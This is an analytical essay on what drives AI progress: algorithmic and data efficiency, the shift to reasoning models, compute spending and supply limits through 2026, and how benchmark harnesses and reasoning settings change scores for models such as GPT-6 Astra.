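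They then trained the transformer and the previous design, the long short-term memory network (LSTM), at a range of sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with compute. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extending these trends to the amounts of compute used in 2023 gives a factor of 352.

A correction to how developers size their models behaves similarly. Until 2022 an influential formula led them to make models too large for the amount of text they trained on. The error cost little in small models and more in big ones. Gundlach and colleagues estimate the following gains at the scale of 2023, from which the last column follows:

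| Change | Compute saved | Share of total, in powers of ten |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and text | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Changes that help equally at any size | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Together | about 3,360-fold | 100% |

So 88% of the explained gain came from two changes whose value rose as budgets rose. A laboratory that adopted both and discovered nothing more would still have seen its measured efficiency improve each year, as long as it kept buying more compute.

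This makes the measured rate of progress depend on the point of comparison. Suppose a company trains a larger model every year with the same methods, using a transformer variant that needs half the compute of an ordinary one. Its efficiency advantage over the LSTM grows by about 63% a year, but its advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at a factor of two, which means zero progress. Both calculations are correct, but the company can use only the second to judge whether its researchers have found anything new.

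The estimate depends heavily on the projection. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million adjustable numbers, far fewer than a commercial system has, and Ho notes in the essay for Epoch AI that the results are extrapolated about five powers of ten beyond the experiments. Researchers have also spent years learning to train transformers well and far less time on large LSTMs, so part of the gap between the two may reflect practice. A factor of 6.5 between 3,360 and 22,000 remains unexplained, though Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data might account for some of it.

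### Better data

Several researchers think data matters more than model design. Beren Millidge argued this in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), and Patel and Han later measured the effects of both in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They chose a published model design and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained the designs on the different collections, and scored the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At their largest budget, 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of better text cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, while six years of better designs cut it by a factor of 3.7.

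Patel and Han warn against concluding that design work mattered little. Much of it made large training runs possible by keeping them from becoming unstable or running out of memory, a benefit that small experiments don't measure. They also suspect that careful filtering of text helps small models more than large ones.

If data is behind much of the efficiency gain, some of the progress that statisticians attribute to ideas came from spending on data. Surge AI, which supplies training data, has had revenue of more than $1 billion, and OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data. Some of the progress attributed to ideas also came from compute used to train other models. DistilBERT, a small model from before the chatbot era, kept 97% of the capability of the large model it learned from, with 3% of the compute. Counting only the small model's compute gives a thirtyfold gain in efficiency, but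 this leaves out the compute used to train the large model.

### Does half of algorithmic progress depend on growing compute?

A forecaster who assumes slower compute growth also has to decide how much to reduce algorithmic progress. Half, measured in powers of ten, is a natural first guess. It would mean that if training runs had stayed the same size between 2012 and 2023, methods would have improved about 150-fold instead of 22,000-fold.

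The experiments suggest that half is roughly right for that period, and perhaps a little low. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that for models trained with 10¹⁶ FLOP, a decade of better methods may have cut the compute needed by as little as 20-fold. Measured in powers of ten, that is 37% of their 3,360-fold total, so the other 63% depended on larger training runs. This share is below 88% because the transformer also helps small models somewhat. If the unexplained factor of 6.5 were added to the total and came entirely from improvements that work at any size, the dependent share would drop to about 51%.

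Patel and Han's results support the same conclusion. When they kept training runs small, better data and design together raised efficiency 1.57-fold a year, which is about 40% of a threefold gain on a logarithmic scale. Some of the remaining 60% may not depend on scale, because they used easier tests and left out some kinds of improvement, including those to synthetic data.

These figures all concern the compute used to train the finished model. They assume that researchers would still have run the experiments needed to find the same methods. If smaller budgets had also prevented some discoveries, the dependent share would be larger. A method like the transformer is hard to recognise without big experiments, because its advantage looks modest in small ones.

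Researchers might also have adapted if compute had been scarce. In an appendix, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that past progress favoured large training runs, and illustrates this with an extreme model in which better methods stop helping once there is too little compute to exploit them. But it adds that laboratories may have developed methods suited to large scale because they expected their budgets to grow. Had they expected flat budgets, they would have looked for methods that work well at a fixed size. Nobody knows how many such methods exist, so the estimate of half is better treated as a description of what happened up to 2023 than as a constant to use in forecasts. The estimate is also based on pretraining, and from 2024 much of the progress came from elsewhere.

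### GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and the turn to reasoning

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025. It used about ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4, and the run was too large for a single cluster of chips, so engineers had to join several together. OpenAI charged customers 15 times as much as for GPT-4o for input text and ten times as much for output text, according to *GPT 4.5*, a page of technical notes. Many people were disappointed with the model. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, believes that OpenAI itself thought it was worse at programming than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic.

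Larger pretraining was still producing the usual improvement, even though the disappointment with GPT-4.5 looked like evidence that it had stopped working. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* estimates how much GPT-4.5 should have gained over GPT-4 from ten times the compute. The estimate is based on the relationship between compute and scores in eight Llama 3 models, which Meta released within eight months of one another and which therefore used similar methods. GPT-4.5 did about as well as predicted, or better. However, other ways of using chips had become much cheaper for the same result.

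Those other ways were mainly reinforcement learning and the reasoning models it produced. Reinforcement learning needs a model that sometimes succeeds, because a model that never solves a problem gets no reward to learn from. Millidge argues that reinforcement learning began to work on language models partly because pretraining had made them good enough to earn some reward from the start. So earlier spending on pretraining helped make this alternative work.

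GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which would make it the first main GPT model to use less than its predecessor. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to OpenAI's decision to expand post-training on a smaller model.

The supply of chips was a major reason for that decision. Each earlier generation of GPT had used about a hundred times the compute of the last, and another such step would have taken about 10²⁷ FLOP. In *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article from the news site Transformer, You estimates that OpenAI had about 500,000 chips at the start of 2025 and would have had to use about half of them for three months. It needed those chips for customers and experiments. It could have waited a year for new data centres, but it was under pressure to release something better by the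 summer, and a reasoning model could be ready by then.

### What the turn did to the curve

The Epoch Capabilities Index rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* finds a break in the same month on its own scale, with the growth rate rising from 0.352 to 0.689 a year. The break may not be real, because when Ho and his co-authors ran the same detection method on artificial data with a constant trend, it reported an acceleration 38% of the time. If it is real, reasoning models are probably the cause. Every model that set a new record after October 2024 was a reasoning model, and Ho and his co-authors also consider reasoning the likely cause, although OpenAI released its first reasoning models only in September 2024, five months after the break.

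The faster pace may not last. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argues in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that developers had been using up a one-time advantage. He estimates from OpenAI's charts for a mathematics competition that a hundred times as much reinforcement learning raised o1's score from about 33% to 66%, and that going from 20% to 80% would take about 10,000 times as much.

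Developers could multiply reinforcement learning compute this way only while it was a tiny part of the total. Kokotajlo saw the same limit behind the recent rise in time horizons. If reinforcement learning uses 1% of training compute, increasing it tenfold adds 9% to the total. If it uses half, the same increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) likewise expected that progress might slow once reinforcement learning had absorbed the available compute. Ord adds that most of the later gains would have to come from letting models reason for longer, which makes each use more expensive.

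The 2026 data are enough to reject the simplest version of this explanation, that switching to reasoning produced a single jump. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that early reasoning models gained as much as they would have from ten times the pretraining compute. That gain is about 0.39 on the scale used in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. The faster trend exceeds the old one by about 0.34 a year, so a single gain of that size would have sustained the faster pace for about 14 months, until about June 2025. But the Epoch Capabilities Index kept rising at about 16 points a year between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, as fast as in the year before.

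Continued growth in reinforcement learning could explain that, and Ord's argument allows for it, since he expected appreciable slowing from 2027 rather than in 2026. Epoch AI researchers quoted by Transformer in 2025 thought post-training compute could keep growing at the same pace for not much more than a year. The argument is therefore still mostly untested. Results from 2027 will be hard to interpret too, because new data centres may let developers enlarge pretraining again, and Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5. Overall progress could then stay steady even if gains from reinforcement learning ran out, because gains from pretraining would replace them.

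### Would another choice of method have produced another trend?

Progress across the field would probably have been slower if nobody had developed the transformer or anything as good. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that by 2023, developers would have needed 352 times as much compute to reach the same accuracy with LSTMs. The compute used to train notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year, so LSTMs would have been about four years behind, and the delay would have grown with every further increase in scale. Investors might also have been less willing to pay for that scale, which would have slowed progress further.

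The shift to reasoning had a smaller but still large effect, if the older trend is a fair guide to what would have happened without it. The Epoch Capabilities Index rose by about 8 points a year before the shift and about 15 points a year after it. Over the 29 months from April 2024 to September 2026, the faster pace added about 17 points, which would have taken another two years at the older pace. Without the shift, even the older pace might not have continued, because OpenAI did not have enough spare chips in 2025 for the next large pretraining run.

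These are the delays we would expect if every developer had overlooked the better method. If OpenAI alone had stayed with larger pretraining in 2024, the delay would probably have been much shorter. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, came close to o1 within months and with less training compute. It had OpenAI's example to follow, so its speed doesn't prove that it would have found the method by itself. But several companies' language models had become good enough for reinforcement learning at about the same time.

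## What decides how fast compute can grow?

A laboratory's R&D compute is the product of three numbers:

R&D compute = dollars spent on compute × computation per dollar × share given to R&D

The yearly growth factor for R&D compute is the product of the growth factors for total compute spending, the share that goes to R&D, and the amount of computation each dollar buys. The best public example comes from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus that US law requires before a company sells shares to the public. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that the company's spending on compute and infrastructure rose 3.8-fold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, from $2.33 billion to $8.95 billion. The share that went to training, research and internal use rose from at least 52% to at least 66%,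 or by a factor of about 1.3. Together these increases raised Anthropic's R&D spending on compute nearly fivefold, before counting any fall in the price of computation. The 1.3 is rough because both shares are minimums and include employees' everyday use of Claude.

The share of compute used for R&D has little room left to grow. Raising it from 66% to 100% would give a one-time 1.5-fold increase in R&D compute and leave no compute for customers.

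Computation per dollar keeps improving, but slowly. *Slowdown After 2028*, a 2025 forum essay, puts the gain at about 1.4-fold a year. A reply to the essay estimates that chip makers' profit margins account for at most about 60% of the cost of a training system. Even if margins were that high and competition removed them entirely, buyers would get a one-time gain equal to a little under three years of ordinary improvement.

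Most of the growth has therefore come from spending. The essay compares the systems that trained frontier models in 2024, which cost $4 billion to $5 billion each, with a system OpenAI planned for 2026 in Abilene, Texas, costing $22 billion to $28 billion. Between the two, the cost per system grows about 2.35-fold a year.

Spending on data centres can't outgrow the economy this quickly for long. The four US companies that spend most on them expect to invest about $730 billion in 2026, roughly 1.8 times as much as in 2025. That is about 2.4% of the US economy, assuming a total of $31 trillion. If their spending kept growing 1.8-fold a year while the economy grew 5% a year before adjusting for inflation, it would reach a fifth of the economy in 2030 and about 60% in 2032. Epoch AI gives that same 60% as the share of US output that goes to all workers' pay. Some of the money is spent abroad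 and some has nothing to do with AI, but leaving out half of it would delay these dates by little more than a year.

### Spending and revenue in 2026

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) collects the four companies' own forecasts of their 2026 capital spending. The January figure for Microsoft is an estimate.

| Company | Forecast in January | Forecast in October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
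| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Microsoft | over $140 billion | $170 billion |
| Total | over $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon spent about $410 billion on capital expenditure in 2025, according to Financial Times figures that Tom's Hardware reported in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, they spent over $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier. These figures come from the companies' own results, but they cover more than AI. For example, only $51 billion of Amazon's $79 billion that quarter went to its cloud division.

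OpenAI has not made its accounts public, so its figures are less certain. In February 2026 it told investors it aimed to spend about $600 billion on compute by 2030. A company presentation from July, reported by the Financial Times, put spending on compute and infrastructure at about $856 billion between 2026 and 2030 (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). That is 43% more, but part of the increase may come from adding "infrastructure" to the category. OpenAI expected revenue to rise from about $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030, or about 77% a year.

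The more recent figures come from unnamed sources. *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (The Information, 2026) cites people familiar with OpenAI's finances, who said the company would spend $45 billion more cash than it took in during 2026, about 80% above its forecast, and another $40 billion in 2027. They expected revenue to triple from $35 billion to $105 billion in 2027. *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says 'enterprise run rate doubled'* (Dina, 2026) adds that third-quarter revenue reached $10 billion and the operating loss about $13.5 billion. That revenue equals $40 billion a year, which is hard to reconcile with the annual recurring revenue of nearly $70 billion that Axios reported in September, also from unnamed sources.

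Anthropic's figures are more reliable because they come from its prospectus. Revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, 14 times as much as a year earlier. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, cites a Bloomberg report of $16.8 billion for the third quarter alone.

### From revenue to the next order of chips

Revenue from customers helps pay for more chips, and Anthropic's revenue grew much faster than its spending on compute. Anthropic had $0.40 of revenue for each dollar it spent on compute in the first quarter of 2025 and $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. The company also told investors that customers wanted more than its chips could supply, so ordering more chips would probably have increased sales.

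Anthropic has to order computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said the company could go bankrupt if it planned for tenfold revenue growth in a year and got only fivefold. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* (2026) reports that quarterly revenue growth slowed from about 140% in the second quarter to about 45% in the third. Sustained for a year, the first rate would multiply revenue by 33 and the second by 4.4. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest compute deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver the hardware. Revenue at the third-quarter pace would be about $67 billion a year.

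Lenders finance some of the growth in compute. In one arrangement, a specially created company borrows money, buys chips and rents them to Anthropic, while the chip maker Broadcom guarantees the debt. The first such deal raised $35 billion, and Broadcom announced another worth $63 billion in October. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute, at least while suppliers are willing to take on some of the risk. But the risk is concentrated in a few firms. Amazon and Google both invest in Anthropic and rent chips to it, and 48% of its revenue comes through their cloud marketplaces and Microsoft's. If one of them lost confidence in Anthropic, it could lose funding, chips and customers at the same time.

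Investors also distinguish between developers. Anthropic raised more than $100 billion when it listed its shares in November 2026. In early December, OpenAI was still trying to complete a reduced funding round of $20 billion, and borrowing is expensive for it because it has no credit rating.

More efficient methods can raise or lower spending on compute. They let developers do the same work with fewer chips, and several commentators predicted lower spending after DeepSeek matched larger models with about a tenth of the compute. Epoch AI argued that spending would rise instead. Efficient methods make a large training run more rewarding, because the same budget produces a better model. They also make AI services cheaper, so customers buy more. If the cost of a task halves, spending rises by half when customers order three times as many tasks, but falls by a quarter when they order only one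 and a half times as many.

Spending on AI compute rose more than a thousandfold while methods were improving, which is Epoch AI's main evidence that efficiency gains can increase spending. It shows that efficiency gains don't always reduce spending, but it doesn't show that they caused the rise, since growing optimism about AI could have driven both the spending and the improvements. Spending on computing in general also grew as computation became cheaper, from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1% of US output in 2000, but it shrank as a share of the economy after the dot-com crash. Epoch AI expects spending on AI compute to avoid a similar decline if AI can replace human workers across many industries. Businesses might then spend on compute what they now spend on wages, about a hundred times the 0.6% of output that went on all computing hardware when Epoch AI made the comparison.

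### The case for a slowdown

In 2025 Epoch AI argued that compute growth would soon slow, because larger projects take longer and investors proceed in steps. Few investors would pay for a thousandfold expansion before knowing what it will earn. They would rather pay for a tenfold expansion, see how the resulting products sell, and then decide about the next. Epoch AI estimated how long a laboratory has to wait at each scale:

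| What the laboratory needs | Investment | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

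If spending takes two years to grow tenfold, it grows about 3.2-fold a year. That rate falls to 2.2-fold if the tenfold increase takes three years, and to 1.8-fold if it takes four. Epoch AI's best guess was that each tenfold increase adds about a year of waiting. If the trend at the time had continued, OpenAI would have had a trillion-dollar cluster of chips around 2030. With the longer waits, Epoch AI expected it around 2035.

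*Slowdown After 2028* reaches a similar conclusion from cost alone. If the cost of a frontier training system grows 2.35-fold a year, one system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. The essay considers the first figure just about plausible, and the second implausible unless AI has become an enormous commercial success by then. Once budgets stop growing, compute would grow only as fast as price-performance improves, which is 1.4-fold a year. Training systems would have become about 2,000 times as powerful between 2022 and 2028, and the next 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050.

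That may be too pessimistic. The forecast in one reply is growth of about 1.56-fold a year after the boom, because factories would keep increasing their chip output even if investment stopped accelerating. At that rate, the same increase would take 17 years instead of 22.

In the median scenario of Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), investment in the largest training cluster roughly triples each year until it reaches $200 billion in 2030, then grows only 20% a year as power and chips run short. In other scenarios, investment levels off at $30 billion if AI disappoints investors, or reaches $1 trillion if they expect AI to automate most work soon.

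### How these arguments fared in 2026

Spending grew faster in 2026 than in 2025. Fitzgerald's figures imply that the four big companies spent about $250 billion in 2024, so their spending rose by roughly 64% in 2025 and 78% in 2026. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. That is close to the 2.5-fold growth that would result from a 1.8-fold rise in spending and a 1.4-fold rise in capacity per dollar.

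The leading developers also paid for each step before seeing the results of the last. Anthropic has committed $417 billion to computing and infrastructure since the end of 2025, in agreements lasting up to 20 years, and expects to spend another $125 billion to $150 billion on AI chips due between 2028 and 2031. Google reported $924 billion of future purchase commitments. A long wait delays the chips in any single order, but it slows growth only if buyers wait for that order to pay off before placing the next.

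The waiting times appear to be real. Microsoft cut its spending forecast for 2026 by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. Meta will begin leasing a new data centre in Texas in 2028 and one in Louisiana in 2029.

By autumn, investors were also behaving more as Epoch AI had expected. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ* reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft lost almost $900 billion in market value after they published their results. It cites Financial Times figures showing that Amazon, Google and Meta together spent about $45 billion more in the third quarter than their operations brought in. Microsoft had $18.6 billion left over, so the four companies' combined capital spending exceeded their operating cash by about $27 billion, much as Epoch AI had projected in June for a group of five. *Big tech's $750 billion AI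 bet faces strain with slowing core growth* (Love and Soper, 2026) reports that the advertising and retail businesses that pay for much of the construction were growing more slowly. The companies nevertheless kept their plans.

They have also said that they will spend more in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks a combined $1 trillion is likely. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) cites a Bank of America estimate of up to $1.163 trillion for the largest data-centre owners. These totals would be 37% and 59% above 2026. To match the percentage growth of 2026, the four would need to spend about $1.3 trillion. Spending could therefore set another record in 2027 but grow by a smaller percentage, and the forecasting models use percentage growth. However, the forecasts for 2026 rose by about $90 billion during the year, and those for 2027 may rise too.

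OpenAI's plans already fall short of the trend that *Slowdown After 2028* considers unsustainable. On that trend, a single training system in 2030 would cost $770 billion. That is nearly as much as the $856 billion OpenAI plans to spend on all its compute and infrastructure over five years, and more than twice the revenue it hopes to earn in 2030. If $40 billion of the planned spending falls in 2026, spending would have to grow about 77% a year to use up the rest by 2030, well below OpenAI's recent threefold growth. A higher starting figure would imply even slower growth. So even if everything goes as OpenAI hopes, growth in its compute spending will slow.

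If demand is lower than expected, the slowdown will come sooner. In early December The Information reported that servers with Nvidia chips were unsold and rental prices were falling, which seems to conflict with Anthropic's account that demand exceeds supply. Both could be true if the shortage is mainly of particular chips or very large sites.

### Memory, power and permits

However much companies invest, compute can grow only as fast as suppliers can deliver chips and electricity. An AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and feeds it data. One reply to *Slowdown After 2028* estimated in 2025 that AI used only 5% to 10% of the most advanced production lines at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes processors for Nvidia and others. AI chips were taking up TSMC's spare capacity as fast as suppliers could provide memory and packaging, the step that joins the parts.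 A memory shortage can therefore limit AI chip production even when processor factories have spare capacity.

Nobody can end a memory shortage quickly. AI companies can outbid phone and laptop makers for existing memory, but a large increase in supply requires new production lines. Epoch AI estimates that upgrading a processor factory takes two years and building one takes four to five. Those estimates don't cover memory factories, but memory makers also have to build clean rooms and wait for specialised machines. Advanced chip-making equipment takes 12 to 18 months to arrive after it is ordered.

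Some of the delay depends on policy and spending choices. According to Epoch AI, US chip factories took about two and a half years to build between 2010 and 2020, while federal environmental reviews averaged about four and a half years between 2010 and 2018. Legislatures can shorten these reviews, though not the wait for machines. Buyers can also pay for speed. xAI completed its Colossus data centre in 122 days, while most projects of that size take one to two years.

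Electricity involves both kinds of limit. Large US power plants have taken two to six years to build. Epoch AI's 2025 scenarios initially required so much electricity in 2030 that it found the totals implausible and lowered its investment assumptions for the median and aggressive cases. Data centres also need permission to connect to the grid, and officials and grid operators decide who gets it and who pays for the new lines. In June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered six regional grid operators to justify or reform their rules for connecting large users (IBTimes UK, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*, 2026). Anthropic has promised to pay for all the grid upgrades its data centres need and to use less power when demand peaks, which could make approval easier.

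The Texas pause on grid approvals is a policy choice, like US export controls on chips, because whoever suspended the approvals can resume them. Data centres could connect soon after the pause ends if Texas has spare generating capacity, but otherwise more projects would have permission and still have to wait for power plants.

Contracts can make a choice about compute almost as hard to change as a physical limit. IBTimes UK cites a Reuters report that Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion over a decade, about 80% of it under contracts that it cannot cancel or that require payment even if it doesn't use the capacity. Some deals are more flexible. Muppidi and Hirsch's *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business* notes that from 2027 Anthropic can leave its agreement to rent compute from SpaceX with 90 days' notice. Under most of the other contracts, if Anthropic decided in 2028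 that it wanted less compute, it would still have to pay for chips it had ordered in 2026, and would have a strong financial reason to use them.

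## How do deployment choices change what AI systems can do?

After training a model, a company must still decide how long to let it work on each problem, what software to build around it and who may use it. These decisions can change a test score by tens of percentage points without further training. A single capability score is therefore hard to interpret without the test conditions.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

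ARC-AGI-3, a test made by the foundation ARC Prize, consists of puzzle games that come without instructions. Players must discover the rules and the goal by experimenting, and they score higher if they use fewer moves relative to human players. People can solve all the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two results for Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%, both from the day of its launch in September 2026.

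The two runs used different harnesses. A harness is the software that shows the model each screen, keeps a record of the game and carries out the model's moves. ARC Prize's Standard harness works the same way for every company's models, and Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves Astra's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories, so that the model can reuse its earlier work. ARC Prize ran both at six settings for how much Astra reasons before it acts (costs to the nearest thousand dollars):

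| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost | Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with reasoning switched off, which The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes is 34 points higher than its score with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness. Extra reasoning made little difference when the model had access to its earlier reasoning, but a large difference when it didn't. Even then, the gains were uneven, and the model did better with no reasoning than with a little. Maximum effort cost the least in both harnesses,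 possibly because a model that plans better makes fewer unnecessary moves.

The 62.7% figure is better for comparing Astra with other companies' models, because they all use the same interface. The 99.9% figure better indicates what Astra can do inside OpenAI's own products, which have similar memory features. Neither figure measures how well Astra handles open-ended work, since the games have fixed rules and definite goals.

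Many reports, including The Next Web's, exaggerate the trend by comparing Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, although the two scores came from different harnesses. On the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra.

OpenAI tested how the harness, the software around the model, affected Sol's scores in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. It also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the old moves instead of deleting them. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% without any retraining, while it produced a sixth as much output. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's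 own runs of Astra later showed the same effect. A capability chart can therefore rise just because engineers improved the software around an existing model.

Tools make it harder to compare Astra with people. In another harness, Astra could run code, and it wrote search programs and route-finders for individual games. ARC Prize attributes those results to the model and its tools together, and notes that its human testers had no such help. ARC Prize also found that Astra needed fewer moves than the typical successful player on 96% of levels, but this result depends on the harness too, because it comes from runs with the adapter.

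### What an hour of AI work costs

METR's time horizons also depend on a spending decision. Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* explains that METR lets each model keep working, whatever the cost, until more computation stops improving its results. The horizon therefore measures the best a model can do, which may cost more than anyone would pay. Ord estimated that cost from a METR chart of performance against spending. He divided the cost of a task by the time a skilled person would need for it, which gave an hourly rate he could compare with the roughly $120 an hour that the human engineers cost.

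Each model had a task length at which its hourly cost was lowest, and beyond that length, costs rose disproportionately. Grok 4, from xAI, cost $0.40 an hour at that point and $13 an hour where its performance levelled off. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, or roughly $10 and $240 per task, so a task 2.7 times as long cost about 25 times as much. GPT-5 also failed about half of all two-hour tasks, so each one it completed cost about $480, twice the human price.

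Models with longer horizons tended to cost more per hour, and Ord concluded that practical use would fall further and further behind METR's trend. His evidence is thin, because it covers only a handful of models and he thought the prices for OpenAI's models might be several times too high. His conclusion depends on the cost per hour rising, not just the cost per task, since longer tasks also cost more when people do them.

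Ord thinks further gains in AI capability will come mainly from longer reasoning, so he expects the cost of running models to remain a burden. According to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), he reads OpenAI's chart for o1 as showing that a hundred times as much reasoning raises the score on a mathematics competition from about 20% to 80%. A company pays for training once and can spread the cost over all its customers, but it pays for reasoning again with every request.

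Epoch AI accepts that new capabilities can be expensive at first but doubts that they stay expensive. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write) to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to reach the same score. Each token cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, equivalent to about fivefold a year. Epoch AI estimates that costs generally fall very roughly five- to tenfold a year. At that rate, GPT-5's $240 task would cost $24 to $48 a year later.

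Much of the gap that worries Ord would then be temporary. A capability that costs a hundred times what customers will pay becomes affordable in two years if prices fall tenfold a year, and in just under three if they fall fivefold. But prices could start to fall more slowly. Very small models may never manage long tasks, and Epoch AI warns that distilled models tend to do better on benchmarks than their general ability would suggest.

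### Falling prices and rising bills

More detailed price data support both Ord and Epoch AI. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) combined benchmark results with archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025. The price of reaching a given score on tests of science, mathematics and programming fell about five- to tenfold a year, while the price of running whichever model held the record rose three- to eighteenfold a year. Both can happen at once because, for example, if computation becomes ten times cheaper but the next improvement takes a hundred times as much of it, the price of the best result rises tenfold.

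To isolate the effect of better methods on prices, Gundlach and colleagues studied models that anyone can download and run, because competition leaves little profit in their prices. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the price of reaching a given score with these models fell by a factor of 4.6 a year. Cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of about 1.4, which leaves about 3.2 for better methods, with a 90% range from 1.5 to 6.8. Across all models, prices fell fastest for the highest scores, by a factor of about 31 a year, compared with 1.7 for the lowest. So the newest and most expensive capabilities may also fall in price the fastest.

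Developers can also reduce the compute needed to run a model by training it for longer. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that cutting inference compute tenfold takes 10 to 100 times as much training compute. The extra training is worthwhile only for a company that expects a great many requests.

Gundlach and colleagues then estimated how fast scores would have improved at a constant price. Among models that offered the best score for their price, holding price fixed cut the yearly improvement by about half on GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions, but by less than a fifth on mathematics and programming. Some of the apparent progress on science questions may therefore have come from buying more computation per answer. However, this result depends on which models are included, because adjusting for price made no difference among the seven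 record-setting models alone.

Prices kept falling in 2026. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic said in September that Claude Opus 5.5 cost about 40% less per task than Opus 5. Epoch AI estimated in November that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, much faster than the chips' computing capacity.

### Serving customers or doing research

A chip serving customers cannot run experiments at the same time, and companies have divided their compute between the two very differently. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI spent $4 billion on training and research compute in 2024 and $1.8 billion on running its models, a split of 69% to 31%. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's split was roughly even in 2025. TechSpot reports that OpenAI spent $19.2 billion on R&D that year and had a cost of revenue of $7.5 billion, but those figures don't show how it divided its compute, because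 R&D spending normally includes salaries as well as chips. Epoch AI's 2025 spending figures imply that research took 79% of compute spending at MiniMax and 95% at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers with far lower sales.

Anthropic's accounts suggest how much revenue an AI company gives up by using chips for research. In the first half of 2026, it spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and earned nearly $7 in revenue for each of those dollars. Demand already exceeded supply, and Axios reported in April that paying users were running into usage limits and outages. Moving chips from research to customers would probably have raised revenue quickly. Yet the share of compute spending that went to serving customers fell from at most 44% to at most 27% in a year.

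An extra dollar spent on serving customers would have earned less than the average dollar, and Anthropic has to pay its sales partners. Even so, the split between research and serving suggests that it values a dollar of research at more than a dollar of immediate profit. This makes sense because customers can leave for a better model. The blogger thezvi blames Anthropic's slower third-quarter growth partly on models that had fallen behind OpenAI's. But if Anthropic favoured research too heavily, frustrated customers could also leave, and it would have less money for its next order of chips.

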